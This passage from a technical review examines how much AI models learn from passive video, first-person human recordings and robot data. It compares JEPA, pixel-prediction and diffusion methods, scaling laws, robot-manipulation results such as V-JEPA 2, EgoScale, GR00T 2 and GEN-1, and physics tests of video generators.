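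Two theoretical papers describe other things that epiplexity leaves out. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes it as a static quantity that measures how much structure is available but ignores what it takes to learn that structure in a limited time. In *Financial Epiplexity*, Noguer i Alonso (2026) adapts the idea to financial markets, where an investor may learn a lot about prices and still be unable to predict the one that matters. He therefore counts only the structure that improves predictions of a chosen target, after subtracting the bits needed to describe the model.

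The equivalent for a robot would be the structure in its recordings that helps predict a good next movement. The comparisons by Finzi's and Qiu's teams measure the broader structure needed to predict every token in the stream. None of their datasets came from a robot or a head-mounted camera.

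## What models learn from watching video

Most online video is passive, meaning nobody recorded the actions or commands that produced it. Models trained on passive video become much better at recognising motion and can predict the next moments of a scene well enough to help a robot pick up a cup. But adding video to a language model's training data has hardly changed how well the model predicts text, and video generators still break simple laws of physics.

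### Pixels, noise or summaries

Most training on video hides or corrupts part of a clip and scores the model's prediction of the original. The methods differ in what the model has to predict.

The most direct method is to predict the pixels themselves, or tokens made from them, as Henighan's video models did. *LeVJEPA* (Kuhn, Maes and colleagues, 2026) explains that because video is redundant, a model can often copy a missing patch from the next frame when patches are hidden at random, and it learns little from this. VideoMAE, a pixel-predicting method, therefore hides 90% to 95% of the patches, in the same positions in every frame of a clip, which makes the task hard enough to be useful.

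A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In the version that Tong and colleagues use, a program blends a clean frame z₀ with random noise ε:

z_t = (1 − t) × ε + t × z₀

where t is a random number between 0 and 1. The model receives the blend and predicts z₀ − ε, the direction from the noise to the clean frame. Its loss is the squared error. The finished model can start from pure noise and produce a new frame in 25 small steps. This helps when several futures are possible. If a leaf is equally likely to blow left or right, a model that makes one guess at the pixels does best with a blur between the two, while a diffusion model can draw either outcome. But it still has to learn to draw leaves in detail.

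In latent prediction, the model predicts an abstract summary of the hidden part instead of its pixels. LeCun calls this design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, and V-JEPA 2 applies it to video. An encoder turns the visible patches into lists of numbers called features. A smaller network, the predictor, uses them to guess the features of the hidden patches. A second encoder, which receives the whole clip, supplies the answers:

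loss = |predictor(encoder(visible patches)) − target encoder(whole clip)|

If both encoders gave every video the same features, the model could predict them perfectly without learning anything. To prevent this, V-JEPA 2 makes the target encoder a slowly updated average of the main encoder, so training cannot directly adjust the target features to match the predictions.

LeCun favors discarding detail because much of it is unpredictable. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, gives the example of grass in a field. A model that predicts features can ignore the position of each blade and focus on the path of a moving object. For a learner with limited computing power, the object's path is structure it can learn, while the positions of the blades are time-bounded entropy.

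An encoder can also discard too much. V-JEPA 2's features were good for recognising actions but poor for locating things. Object outlines produced from them scored only 22.2 out of 100 for overlap with the correct ones. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) traced this to the training loss, which covered only the hidden patches and so did not train the encoder to keep local detail about the visible ones. Applying the loss to both raised the overlap score to 33.8, but accuracy at recognising motion fell from 72.8% to 62.5%. Applying the same loss at several depths of the encoder recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. With more images and a larger model, the final version reached 47.9 for outlines and 77.7% for motion.

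### Whether discarding detail works better

Kuhn and colleagues, again including LeCun, compared the methods on the same videos with the same amount of compute. They then froze each trained encoder and trained a small classifier on its features. Their own method, LeVJEPA, produces one summary per clip and trains the summaries of small crops to match the summary of the full frame. It keeps different clips from all getting the same summary by forcing the summaries to spread out in a bell curve in every direction.

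| Method | What it predicts | Objects in photographs | Motion in clips | Actions in clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 53.4% | 43.6% | 37.4% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Features of hidden patches | 51.6% | 42.5% | 40.7% |
| LeVJEPA | Summary of the clip | 61.0% | 40.4% | 44.6% |

The photographs come from ImageNet. The motion clips come from Something-Something v2, a collection of videos of people doing simple things to objects, such as pushing a cup. The correct label for each clip depends on how the object moves. The pixel-predicting method beat V-JEPA 2 on two of the three tests and beat both rivals on motion. The results differ for larger models. At a billion parameters each, V-JEPA 2 scored 75.3% on motion and VideoMAEv2 scored 56.1%, but the two trained on different data.

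In *Rethinking JEPA*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) further weaken the contrast between pixel prediction and latent prediction. They trained one encoder by pixel prediction, froze it, and trained a second encoder to predict its features. The second encoder outperformed V-JEPA 2 on standard video tests, so the first must have learned much of what latent prediction needs, even if it also used capacity on other things.

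LeVJEPA gives better evidence that most of a clip is dispensable. Each 16-frame clip has 3,136 patches. An encoder trained on all of them reached 33.9% accuracy on photographs, while one trained on a random 5%, about 157 patches, reached 47.6%. The encoder apparently learned more by having to work out what a clip showed from scattered patches than by seeing all of it. Motion was less redundant, and accuracy on the motion clips fell once the researchers discarded more than 30% of the patches. Longer training made up the difference.

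### What the order of frames adds

A model trained on video might learn only from the individual frames and ignore their order. To test this, Kuhn and colleagues trained DINOv2, a leading method for still images, on single frames from the same videos with the same amount of computing. It scored slightly higher than LeVJEPA on photographs (53.8% against 50.7%) but much lower on the motion clips (16.9% against 30.4%).

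The same pattern holds for much larger models. V-JEPA 2 recognised 77.3% of the motion clips, compared with 55.4% for the best image encoder in the comparison. On ImageNet, V-JEPA 2 scored 85.1%, below the 88.0% of SigLIP 2, which learned from captioned images. These encoders trained on different data, so the gap on motion may not come entirely from training on video.

Video also improves short-term prediction. In one test, a model watches footage from cameras worn by people cooking and gets five guesses at the action that will begin in one second, such as "wash sink". V-JEPA 2 guessed correctly 39.7% of the time, averaged over types of action. The previous best system, which used a language model with 8 billion parameters, reached 27.6%. V-JEPA 2 was less accurate when it predicted further ahead.

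When Assran and colleagues increased their collection from 2 million videos to 22 million, average accuracy on six recognition tests rose by only one percentage point. Selecting YouTube scenes that resembled those in several smaller, well-made datasets improved accuracy by 1.4 points over using unfiltered YouTube videos. Tripling the size of the model added 1.5 points. Clips longer than 64 frames, or 16 seconds, brought no further improvement on these tests, which mostly cover brief actions.

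Models evidently learn far more from some hours of video than from others. V-JEPA 2.1's video collection runs to about 1.7 million hours. Something-Something supplies only 168 of them, about a ten-thousandth, but Mur-Labadia and colleagues drew 17% of their video samples from it because it is full of motion. Part of the benefit may come from similarity between the training footage and the motion test, whose clips are also from Something-Something.

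### Video in a language model's training data

Most models that handle both text and images start from a language model that has already been trained, which makes it hard to tell what the images taught them. Tong and colleagues trained theirs from scratch. Their model used 1.5 billion parameters for each token, and some parameters were reserved for each kind of data. It learned to predict the next token of text and used diffusion to predict video frames.

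One version of the model was trained on 520 billion tokens of web text, and another on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of raw video. At one frame per second and 256 tokens per frame, that much video lasts about 560,000 hours, or roughly the total time 35 children are awake in their first four years. The researchers compared the versions by perplexity, which is e raised to the loss in nats. A perplexity of 13 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens.

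On web text that neither model had trained on, the model trained with video had slightly lower perplexity than the text-only model. On a separate collection of notes, its perplexity was slightly higher. Video therefore had little effect on language performance either way. For comparison, Hoffmann's scaling law predicts that another 520 billion tokens of text would have reduced the loss by about 0.034 nats and perplexity by about 3%.

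Adding captioned images instead of video made perplexity worse. Tong and colleagues think the captions caused this because they differ from ordinary web text, and captions that differed more worsened perplexity more. The images themselves probably did not contribute to the increase.

Adding text to a fixed amount of visual data consistently improved the pictures that the model generated from written descriptions. Both raw video and plain text helped models answer questions about pictures. Models trained on 20 billion tokens of such questions and 80 billion tokens of either video or text answered better than models trained on 100 billion tokens of questions alone, so the benefit did not require video.

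The navigation experiment is better evidence for video. The model received four frames from a robot's camera and a movement written as text, and predicted the resulting view. To plan a route, it predicted where each of 120 sequences of movements would lead after eight steps and chose the one whose final view looked most like a picture of the goal. The researchers then measured how far the planned path was from the one the robot had taken.

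Doubling the navigation data from 50 billion to 100 billion tokens reduced the error moderately. Adding 50 billion tokens of ordinary video instead reduced it more, and video helped more than text or captioned images. In a test with 200 billion tokens in total, the model was competitive with only 1% navigation data. Most of what it needed to predict a changing view evidently came from general data. The finished model also followed kinds of commands it had never trained on, such as "get out of the shadow!", but the evidence is a set of examples with no success rate.

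### Why vision needs more data

Tong and colleagues also asked how a developer should divide extra computing between a larger model and more data. For each of several compute budgets, they trained models of different sizes, found the size with the lowest loss and fitted power laws to the results. The best number of parameters N and of tokens D grew with compute C as follows:

| | Parameters | Tokens | With 100 times the compute |
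|---|---|---|---|
| Language | N ∝ C^0.47 | D ∝ C^0.53 | 9 times the parameters, 11 times the tokens |
| Vision | N ∝ C^0.37 | D ∝ C^0.63 | 5.5 times the parameters, 18 times the tokens |

Vision is described as more data-hungry than text, and the difference grows with model size. The ideal ratio of visual data to text rises as N^0.57, where N is the number of parameters. Compared with a model of a billion parameters, one with 100 billion would need 14 times as much visual data for each token of text, and one with a trillion would need 51 times as much. A fixed mix of visual data and text therefore can't be ideal for models of every size.

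The gap between language and vision narrows in a mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. The exponent for tokens was then 0.59 for language and 0.64 for vision.

These exponents are precise but provide little evidence about video, because the researchers measured the vision loss on still photographs. The model in these runs also received features rather than raw pixels, and those features came from SigLIP 2, which had already learned from images and text. The largest runs used 10²¹ FLOPs, about a ten-thousandth of the compute behind Llama 3 70B, so the forecast for a trillion parameters is a long extrapolation.

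### From watching to handling objects

V-JEPA 2 was the first model in its family to control a robot. Assran and colleagues froze the encoder, which had trained on more than a million hours of video, and trained a new predictor on just under 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm, including the arm's movements. Given the current frame and a possible movement, the predictor estimates the features of the next frame. To reach a goal, the system receives a picture of the desired result and uses the predictor to test many movements. It carries out the one whose predicted features are closest to the picture's, then plans again.

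The team tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten attempts per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements. Octo had trained on more than a million robot recordings and then on the full dataset from which the 62 hours came.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 with 62 hours of robot data | Octo |
|---|---|---|
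| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

In one of the laboratories, the team also tested a diffusion model from NVIDIA's Cosmos family, adapted to the same robot data. V-JEPA 2 picked up and placed the cup in 80% of attempts and the box in 50%, while Cosmos never succeeded with either. Cosmos was trained on about 20 times as much footage, but it had to generate video to evaluate each possible movement. It took four minutes per action, even with a tenth as many candidates, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds.

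These are good results for 62 hours of robot data, but the three systems differ in their training data, their design and how they choose actions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the million hours of video. The researchers also had to try several camera positions to find one that worked, and they gave the system pictures of the intermediate steps for picking and placing.

The later V-JEPA 2.1 grasped a cup in seven of ten attempts, or eight when it planned further ahead, compared with six for V-JEPA 2. Both models succeeded in eight of ten attempts at picking up and placing. Differences of one or two attempts could easily be due to chance. V-JEPA 2.1 failed mostly because it opened or closed the gripper at the wrong moment.

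*V-JEPA Policy* (2026) tests more directly what the earlier training contributes by comparing a robot model whose predictor had already trained on video with one whose predictor started from scratch, on 24 simulated tabletop tasks. On the first 13, the pretrained predictor did better on nine, equally well on one and worse on three. Average success was 57%, compared with 54% from scratch. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) reports a larger benefit from adding V-JEPA 2's features to a robot model. In a real-world task, putting a yellow bowl on a plate, the model with these features did better than the one without them after training on a fifth as many demonstrations.

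Video can also show a robot when to do something. In *VLA-JEPA* (2026), a model trained on videos of people tried again after a failed grasp. Two leading robot models did not, because the demonstrations they trained on never included a second attempt. But on a banana-picking task, the model succeeded only about as often as the better of the two.

A camera cannot record how hard a hand is pressing. *Touch-JEPA* (2026) compared a planner that used V-JEPA 2.1 with one whose features came from hand videos and a small amount of touch data. The V-JEPA 2.1 planner succeeded in 27 of 50 scenes on a grasping and lifting task and 23 of 50 on another object-handling task, while the planner with touch data succeeded in 43 and 42. On the grasping and lifting task, only the planner without touch data failed in 18 scenes, and only the planner with it failed in two. This gap is much too large to be chance,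 so the video features lacked some of the information a robot needs.

### Physics or habit

Video generators offer another way to see what models have learned, because researchers can check whether the videos obey the laws of physics. In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight generators a starting picture and a description of an experiment, then tracked the objects in the resulting videos. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels before landing. This ratio does not depend on the ball's speed or the strength of gravity, so the researchers could check it in pixels.

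Across 40 such tasks and 1,280 videos, the best generator scored 57.76 out of 100. Fifteen of the 100 points are for keeping objects visible and continuous, and a video that does badly on this gets no points for physics, so the score is not the share of physical laws obeyed. The videos often looked smooth and convincing even when the physical quantities measured in them were wrong.

Older scores need more caution. Physics-IQ, a popular test, shows a video generator the start of a real experiment and compares its continuation with the recording. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) found ambiguous instructions in about a third of the test's samples, and many recordings contained irrelevant movement that counted towards the score. Correcting these problems and the scoring formula reversed the order of about a quarter of all pairs in a ranking of six generators.

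*Apple-π* (2026) found that models handled a single physical law, such as gravity, better than a sequence in which the outcome of one law sets the starting conditions for the next, as when an object falls and then hits another. The models also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones, although the laws were the same.

In *Dreaming in Distribution*, Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) tested whether video generators follow the evidence in a scene or fall back on what usually happens. They cut 1,487 videos of accidents and cooking mistakes at the moment when the mishap had become unavoidable, such as when a running child begins to stumble. Without a hint, the generators tended to continue the videos with ordinary activity, so the child would recover and run on. The team then had a language model that can process video describe, from the same opening, what was about to go wrong. Given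 this description, the generators produced videos closer to the real outcome.

Accidents are rare in most footage, so a generator that has learned how often things happen will tend to predict the routine outcome. Yet the footage already indicated a fall by the point where it was cut. The generators could draw the fall when the text described it, but they failed to infer it from the footage. They seem to rely more on what usually happens than on physics, though a model with no grasp of motion would be unlikely to score 57.

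In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind claimed much broader abilities for the generator Veo 3, reporting that it could outline objects, solve simple mazes and do other visual tasks it hadn't been trained to do. If these abilities come from watching video, they would be the best sign so far that video teaches some reasoning. But such generators also learn from captions and follow written instructions, and the accident films show that the inference can come from the text, with the generator only drawing the result.

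### What a child's camera yields

These models are trained mostly on clips that somebody thought worth uploading. A camera on a person or robot records much more repetitive video, and recordings from cameras on children's heads show how much a model can learn from it. The best-known of these recordings, SAYCam, follow three children between the ages of 6 and 32 months.

In a 2024 study in *Science*, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of recordings from one of these children. The model learned to match video frames with the words adults were saying at the time. Given a word and four pictures from the child's recordings, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) repeated the study with automatic transcripts from all three children, about seven times as much data, and found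 that models could learn words from each child's recordings. So a realistic stream of video and speech contains enough information to connect common words with objects, but the video alone would not have taught the model any words.

Models can also learn to see from such footage without any speech. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023), the best models reached about 70% of the performance of a strong model trained on ImageNet. *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (2024) reports that models trained on the children's recordings as video recognised objects more robustly than models trained on the same frames as separate pictures. Kuhn and colleagues trained models on eight long films of people walking through cities. After 12 hours of training on a single home graphics card,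 a very small model's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 8.9% to 25.2%.

SAYCam, which three babies filmed in four homes, lacks variety. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) found that a model trained on it did very poorly on Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos filmed by 923 adults at 74 sites. Two hundred hours of Ego4D come from about 50 people, while 200 hours of SAYCam can come from one child, whose kitchen and toys appear again and again. A newer collection, BabyView, has 863 hours from 31 children, according to *EgoBabyVLM* (2026). The additional homes may matter more than the additional hours.

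### How this compares with the low estimate for video

By the estimate derived from Finzi's work, a trillion tokens of video hold about a twelfth as much structure as a trillion tokens of text, and doubling the video adds only 22% more structure. Several of these results fit that estimate. Training V-JEPA 2 on eleven times as many videos raised its accuracy by one point. An encoder learned more from 5% of each clip than from all of it. Half a million hours of video barely changed a language model's perplexity. A sceptic would conclude that models quickly learn how things look and move, and that further footage mostly repeats what they have already learned.

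Optimists can answer that the methods are still crude. LeVJEPA matched or beat V-JEPA 2 on photographs with a fifth to a twentieth of the computing, so much of the computing used to train earlier models was unnecessary. Accuracy on photographs rose by 9.5 points when Kuhn and colleagues trained on a broader collection of video instead of a small set of action clips. The encoders are also small, with at most 2 billion parameters, and V-JEPA 2 was still getting steadily better at anticipating actions as its size increased.

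The optimists' best argument concerns the estimate itself. It depends on Henighan's finding that the ideal size of a video model grows as C^0.71, which leaves little of any extra compute for more data. Tong's team found C^0.37 for vision. Putting 0.37 into the formula that Finzi's team used gives

β = 0.14 / (1 − 0.37) ≈ 0.22

instead of 0.48, or 0.72 after their correction. At 0.22, doubling the data would add about 71% more structure, more than the 64% for text. This is not a new estimate, because it combines an exponent for photographs with one for video, and the two studies measure loss differently. But there is a precedent for such a revision. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found an exponent of 0.73 for text, and two years later Hoffmann's experiments brought it down to about 0.5. The claim that video runs out of structure quickly is therefore much less secure than the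 claim that it contains less per token than text.

The evidence on abilities is firmer. Training on video clearly helps models recognize motion and predict the next second or so, and it reduces the amount of robot data they need. There is no good evidence yet that it improves reasoning or language. Tong's test of the effect on language is the most careful, but it used a model that was tiny by current standards and video sampled at one frame per second, which removes most of the motion that distinguishes video from photographs. After training on a million hours of video, V-JEPA 2 could predict how a scene would change, but it could not choose a robot arm's movements until it had also trained on 62 hours of data that recorded those movements.

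## What first-person and robot recordings add

Robots handle objects better when their models train on recordings that include a person's or a robot's movements. More hours have helped at every amount developers have tried, but each further gain takes about twice as many hours as the one before. Nearly all of these systems also needed between a few minutes and thousands of hours of data from the robot itself.

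### What a video leaves out

A video of someone opening a jar shows the hand turning and the lid coming loose. It does not show how hard the fingers pressed, what they felt just before the lid gave way, or what commands moved the muscles. It also shows only one outcome, so it cannot be used to check whether a looser grip would have slipped.

An action label fills part of this gap by recording the movement or command that accompanied each moment. Action labels take up very little space. Suppose a robot with two seven-jointed arms stores 14 joint commands 50 times per second, at 4 bytes each:

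14 × 50 × 4 = 2,800 bytes per second

Raw video from a high-definition camera takes up about 67,000 times as many bytes as the commands. Even when the video is compressed to 8 megabits per second, the commands are less than 0.3% of its size.

The commands can still matter most for control, because they are what the model has to produce. Training adjusts a robot model until its commands resemble the recorded ones, so without recorded commands there is nothing to compare its output with. This is why V-JEPA 2 needed 62 hours of labelled robot data after a million hours of video. Conditional epiplexity reflects this, since it measures only the structure a model needs to predict the commands from the images.

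Developers can sometimes infer a substitute for the missing labels. NVIDIA describes a method called LAPA, which trained on more than 181,000 unlabelled internet videos. It compresses the change between two frames into a short code that stands in for an action. NVIDIA reports a 6.22% improvement on real-world tasks and pretraining that was over 30 times more efficient. But the model still needs some labelled robot data to learn which motor command goes with which code.

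### Watching and trying

Even with action labels, a model can mistake a coincidence for a cause. Suppose a camera films people carrying opaque mugs, half of them full and half nearly empty. People hold nine in ten of the full mugs with the whole hand, and nine in ten of the nearly empty ones by the fingertips. Full mugs spill 10% of the time in a whole-hand grip and 30% of the time in a fingertip grip. For nearly empty mugs, the figures are 1% and 3%. The whole-hand grip is therefore safer for every mug, but the recordings suggest the opposite:

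whole hand: 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 1% = 9.1% spilled

fingertips: 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 3% = 5.7% spilled

The whole-hand grip looks worse because people use it on the mugs most likely to spill. A model without information about how full the mugs are would learn to use the fingertip grip instead. More footage would not help, because it would only make the same misleading averages more precise.

A robot that chose its grip at random would use each grip on the same mix of mugs. It would spill 5.5% of the mugs it held with the whole hand and 16.5% of those it held with the fingertips. Statisticians call choosing the grip this way an intervention. They write P(spill | grip) for the chance of a spill after seeing someone use a grip, and P(spill | do(grip)) for the chance after choosing the grip regardless of the mug.

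In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described a related error. Their example is a model that learns to drive from recordings that show the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the model can predict braking from the light and ignore a pedestrian in the road. When the model drives by itself, the light comes on only after the model brakes, so the model does not brake for the pedestrian. In their experiments, giving a model more information could make it perform worse. A limited number of trials, or questions to an expert, helped identify which inputs mattered.

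Passive recordings are still useful. A model can learn from video that dropped cups fall, without a controlled experiment. A robot can also imitate a person successfully without understanding causes, provided it perceives what the person perceived and faces similar situations.

### From ordinary video to a robot's own trials

NVIDIA describes the training data for GR00T N1, an earlier robot model, as a pyramid. Web data and human videos form the base, simulated data the middle, and recordings from real robots the top. There is less data towards the top, but it more closely resembles what the robot will encounter. The table lists the main kinds of real recording, starting with the kind least like what a robot encounters.

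| Kind of recording | What it records | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary video | Objects, places and events of every kind | The actor's viewpoint, measured movements, forces |
| First-person video | Roughly what the person saw while acting | Exact hand positions, forces, touch |
| First-person video with hand tracking | The positions of the wrists and finger joints | Forces, touch, the robot's own limits |
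| Hand-held or wearable grippers | The movements of a simple tool that a robot can also carry | Finger skills, the robot's motor commands |
| Teleoperation | The robot's commands, joint positions and camera images | The speed and feel of a human hand |
| The robot's own trials | The results of the model's own choices, including failures | Success at tasks the model cannot yet do |

Hand tracking turns first-person video into something close to a robot recording. *EgoDex* (2025), a public dataset, pairs such video with the 3D positions of the head, arms, wrists and every finger joint. Software can also estimate hand positions from ordinary first-person video afterwards, but less accurately. But O'Shei (2026) points out in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that such recordings lack the turning forces at the joints, the sense of touch and the motor limits of any specific robot.

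Human and robot bodies also differ in shape, which causes large errors. In *λ0* (2026), a team at Alibaba reports that when it converted people's movements into movements for a humanoid robot called the G1, the robot's hands were initially off by an average of 17 centimetres, far enough to miss a cup. Several rounds of correction reduced the error to just under 4 centimetres. The team also replaced the human arms in the video with drawings of the robot's arms.

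A person can avoid some of this conversion by wearing the robot's tool. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes how Generalist, a robotics company, gives people wearable pincers that capture small movements and images as they work. However, pincers can't record how five fingers roll a pen.

Teleoperation needs no conversion, because the person steers the robot itself. Generalist argues that it produces slow and less fluid movements, since operators cannot feel what the robot touches, see the scene poorly and have to cope with delays. Each demonstration also takes more labour. For closing a laptop and pulling a curtain, the Alibaba team needed 141 person-seconds per teleoperated demonstration and 33 per human one. A model trained on 200 human demonstrations per task scored 53.3%, while one trained on 50 teleoperated demonstrations scored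 60.0%. The human demonstrations took about 1.9 hours of labour and the teleoperated ones about 2.0, so similar amounts of labour gave similar performance, at least on these two tasks.

Only the robot's own trials show what happens when the model chooses the action. In reinforcement learning, the robot attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, used this method to train its π*0.6 model in 2025. On some of the hardest tasks, the training more than doubled the work the robot completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. But a robot that almost never succeeds gets little useful feedback, so developers usually train on human or teleoperated recordings first.

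### EgoScale's 21,000 hours

The clearest evidence on first-person video comes from NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a robot model on 20,854 hours of people working with their hands. Software estimated the hand positions in most of the footage and converted them into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 joints. The model learned to predict the person's next wrist and finger movements.

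The team trained separate versions on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours. The team then trained each version on teleoperated demonstrations of the test tasks, usually 100 per task. The five tasks included separating one card from a deck and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe. The average score, which gives partial credit for unfinished attempts, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000.

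The error in predicting human movements also fell steadily. Zheng and colleagues fitted this law to it:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

The paper defines D as the number of hours, but the formula would then give a negative error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. The constants make sense if D is in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, and by about 0.002 with each doubling. The fit is very close (R² = 0.998), but it uses only five points.

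The scores on the robot tasks rose by 41 points over 4.3 doublings of footage, or about 9.5 points per doubling on average. Zheng and colleagues see "no evidence of diminishing returns". That is fair for the gain per doubling, but the gain per added hour falls quickly, because going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours takes ten times as much additional footage as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

The labels mattered as well as the footage. When the researchers trained on wrist movements without finger movements, the robot did badly on all the tasks, often gripping tools too weakly or closing its hand too early.

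To learn new tasks from a single robot demonstration, the model also needed closely matched human and robot recordings. People and a teleoperated robot performed 344 tabletop tasks in similar scenes, with the same camera arrangement and motion-tracking equipment, producing about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings. After training on them, the model received one robot demonstration and 100 human demonstrations of a new task. It folded a shirt in 88% of attempts and, with one robot demonstration for each bottle, unscrewed bottle caps in 55%. Versions trained without the large video collection, or without the matched recordings, failed.

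### Hundreds of thousands of hours

NVIDIA's GR00T 2, announced in November 2026, used about twenty times as much human video. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts its training data at about 403,000 hours of first-person video, 10,000 hours from hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. In a controlled experiment, a measure of progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70% as NVIDIA increased the amount of human video. The article does not give the number of hours used for each result, so it is unknown how much each doubling added or whether the gains had begun to level off.

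In its announcement, NVIDIA emphasises how quickly the finished model learns. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that the model completed 40 of 50 tasks at least once without demonstrations. 易 reports that the average success rate in this test was only 40%. It rose to 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five. The five together took less than three minutes to record.

GR00T 2 also learned some tasks without any robot demonstrations of them. It lined a laboratory funnel with wet filter paper in 65% of attempts after seeing only people do it, and assembled a toy truck in 60% after training on recordings from hand-held grippers. Training still required general movement data from the robots themselves. A few minutes of data per task was enough only because the model had already trained on teleoperation recordings that ran to more hours than the human video in EgoScale.

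Generalist relies less on robot data. In Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, the company describes training on 270,000 hours of people and machines handling objects. It found that the error on a new task followed a power law in the amount of earlier training data:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

D is the number of recorded movement sequences, and D_c and α are constants fitted separately for each task. Models with a billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with 6 or 7 billion continued to improve. A developer using too small a model could therefore wrongly blame the data when improvement stops.

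For GEN-1, released in April 2026, the collection grew to more than half a million hours. Generalist says it trained the base model without robot data, and that the model then needed about one hour of robot data per task. Models trained from scratch succeeded 19% of the time on average, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 99% for GEN-1. These averages match the company's results for only three tasks: servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones.

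The increase from 19% to 64% is good evidence that the earlier training helped. The increase from 64% to 99% is much weaker evidence that the extra hours helped, because GEN-1 also had more computing power, better training methods and reinforcement learning.

The next model needed even less robot data, but for easier tasks. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports 59% success on short, simple tasks after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. Brief training on five minutes of data per task raised the success rate to 83%. Radical Ventures, an investor in Generalist, says the model was still improving smoothly after eight months of pretraining. That may mean the model could have learned more from the data, but it does not show how performance depends on the number of hours recorded.

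### Whether human video can replace robot data

Physical Intelligence found that a model's earlier robot training determines how much it gains from human video (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025). The benefit appeared only once the model had trained on enough robot data. Without that training, the model represented human and robot recordings separately, so what it learned from one did not carry over to the other. The two sets of representations overlapped more as the robot data became more varied. On its page about this work, Physical Intelligence attributes the change only to the quantity and diversity of robot data from other tasks.

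This seems to conflict with GEN-1, whose base model was trained without robot data. One possible explanation is that Generalist's pincers already make human movements resemble a robot's. EgoScale does something similar by converting finger positions into robot joint angles. Without a step like this, a model may have to learn how human movements correspond to a robot's from varied robot data.

*Humanoid Loco-Manipulation With Discrete VLA Model* (2026) measures the two contributions separately in simulation. A humanoid model pretrained without robot or human recordings succeeded in 53 of 180 attempts. Adding recordings from humanoid robots raised this to 119, and then adding EgoDex's human recordings raised it to 138. The robot data contributed most of the gain, though it might have contributed less if the researchers had added the human data first.

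易 reports that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, completed 74.8% of tasks in a robot simulation with the help of agent software, more than several specialised robot models did. But it took an average of 18.6 seconds to decide on each action, while a small version of GR00T 2 takes about an eighth of a second. Robot recordings may therefore help more with acting quickly and precisely than with working out what to do.

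### Do gains follow the logarithm of the hours?

The most detailed published figures come from λ0, Alibaba's humanoid model. For *Towards a General Humanoid Loco-Manipulation Model via Egocentric Whole-Body Human Data Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used cameras and body trackers to record 500 hours of people carrying, cleaning and tidying. They trained versions of λ0 on different shares of these recordings, using the same robot demonstrations for each. Each version made ten attempts at each of four tasks, such as moving a chair or throwing away a bottle.

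| Hours of whole-body recordings | Average task progress | Points gained per added hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9% | |
| 25 | 64.2% | 0.17 |
| 50 | 67.3% | 0.12 |
| 125 | 72.1% | 0.06 |
| 250 | 76.4% | 0.03 |
| 500 | 80.4% | 0.02 |

From 25 hours upwards, each doubling of the hours added between 3 and 4.3 points, so the scores followed the logarithm of the hours quite closely. The gain from each extra hour fell about tenfold over the same range. With only 40 attempts per version, a difference of 4 points could be due to chance. But if the recordings made no difference, all six scores would rise in order only once in 720 times.

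Recordings that matched the robot's whole body were especially valuable. Without those 500 hours, λ0 completed 22.5% of its attempts, compared with 62.5% for the full version. Leaving out an earlier round of training on hand movements from seven other datasets reduced success only to 50%. Those datasets do not show how a person walks or bends while carrying something, which a humanoid also has to learn.

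*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) found a similar trend with 0, 1,958, 3,915, 5,873 and 7,831 hours of first-person video. The robot data, the number of training steps and the final demonstrations stayed the same. Success on four real-world tasks rose with every increase. The first quarter of the video brought a substantial improvement, which fits a pattern of diminishing returns.

None of these curves had levelled off, but their logarithmic trends cannot continue forever. At 9.5 points per doubling of data, EgoScale's score would reach its maximum of 1 (100 points) at about 170,000 hours. Its prediction error would reach zero at about 3 million hours, which is impossible because people do the same task in different ways, so nobody could predict every movement.

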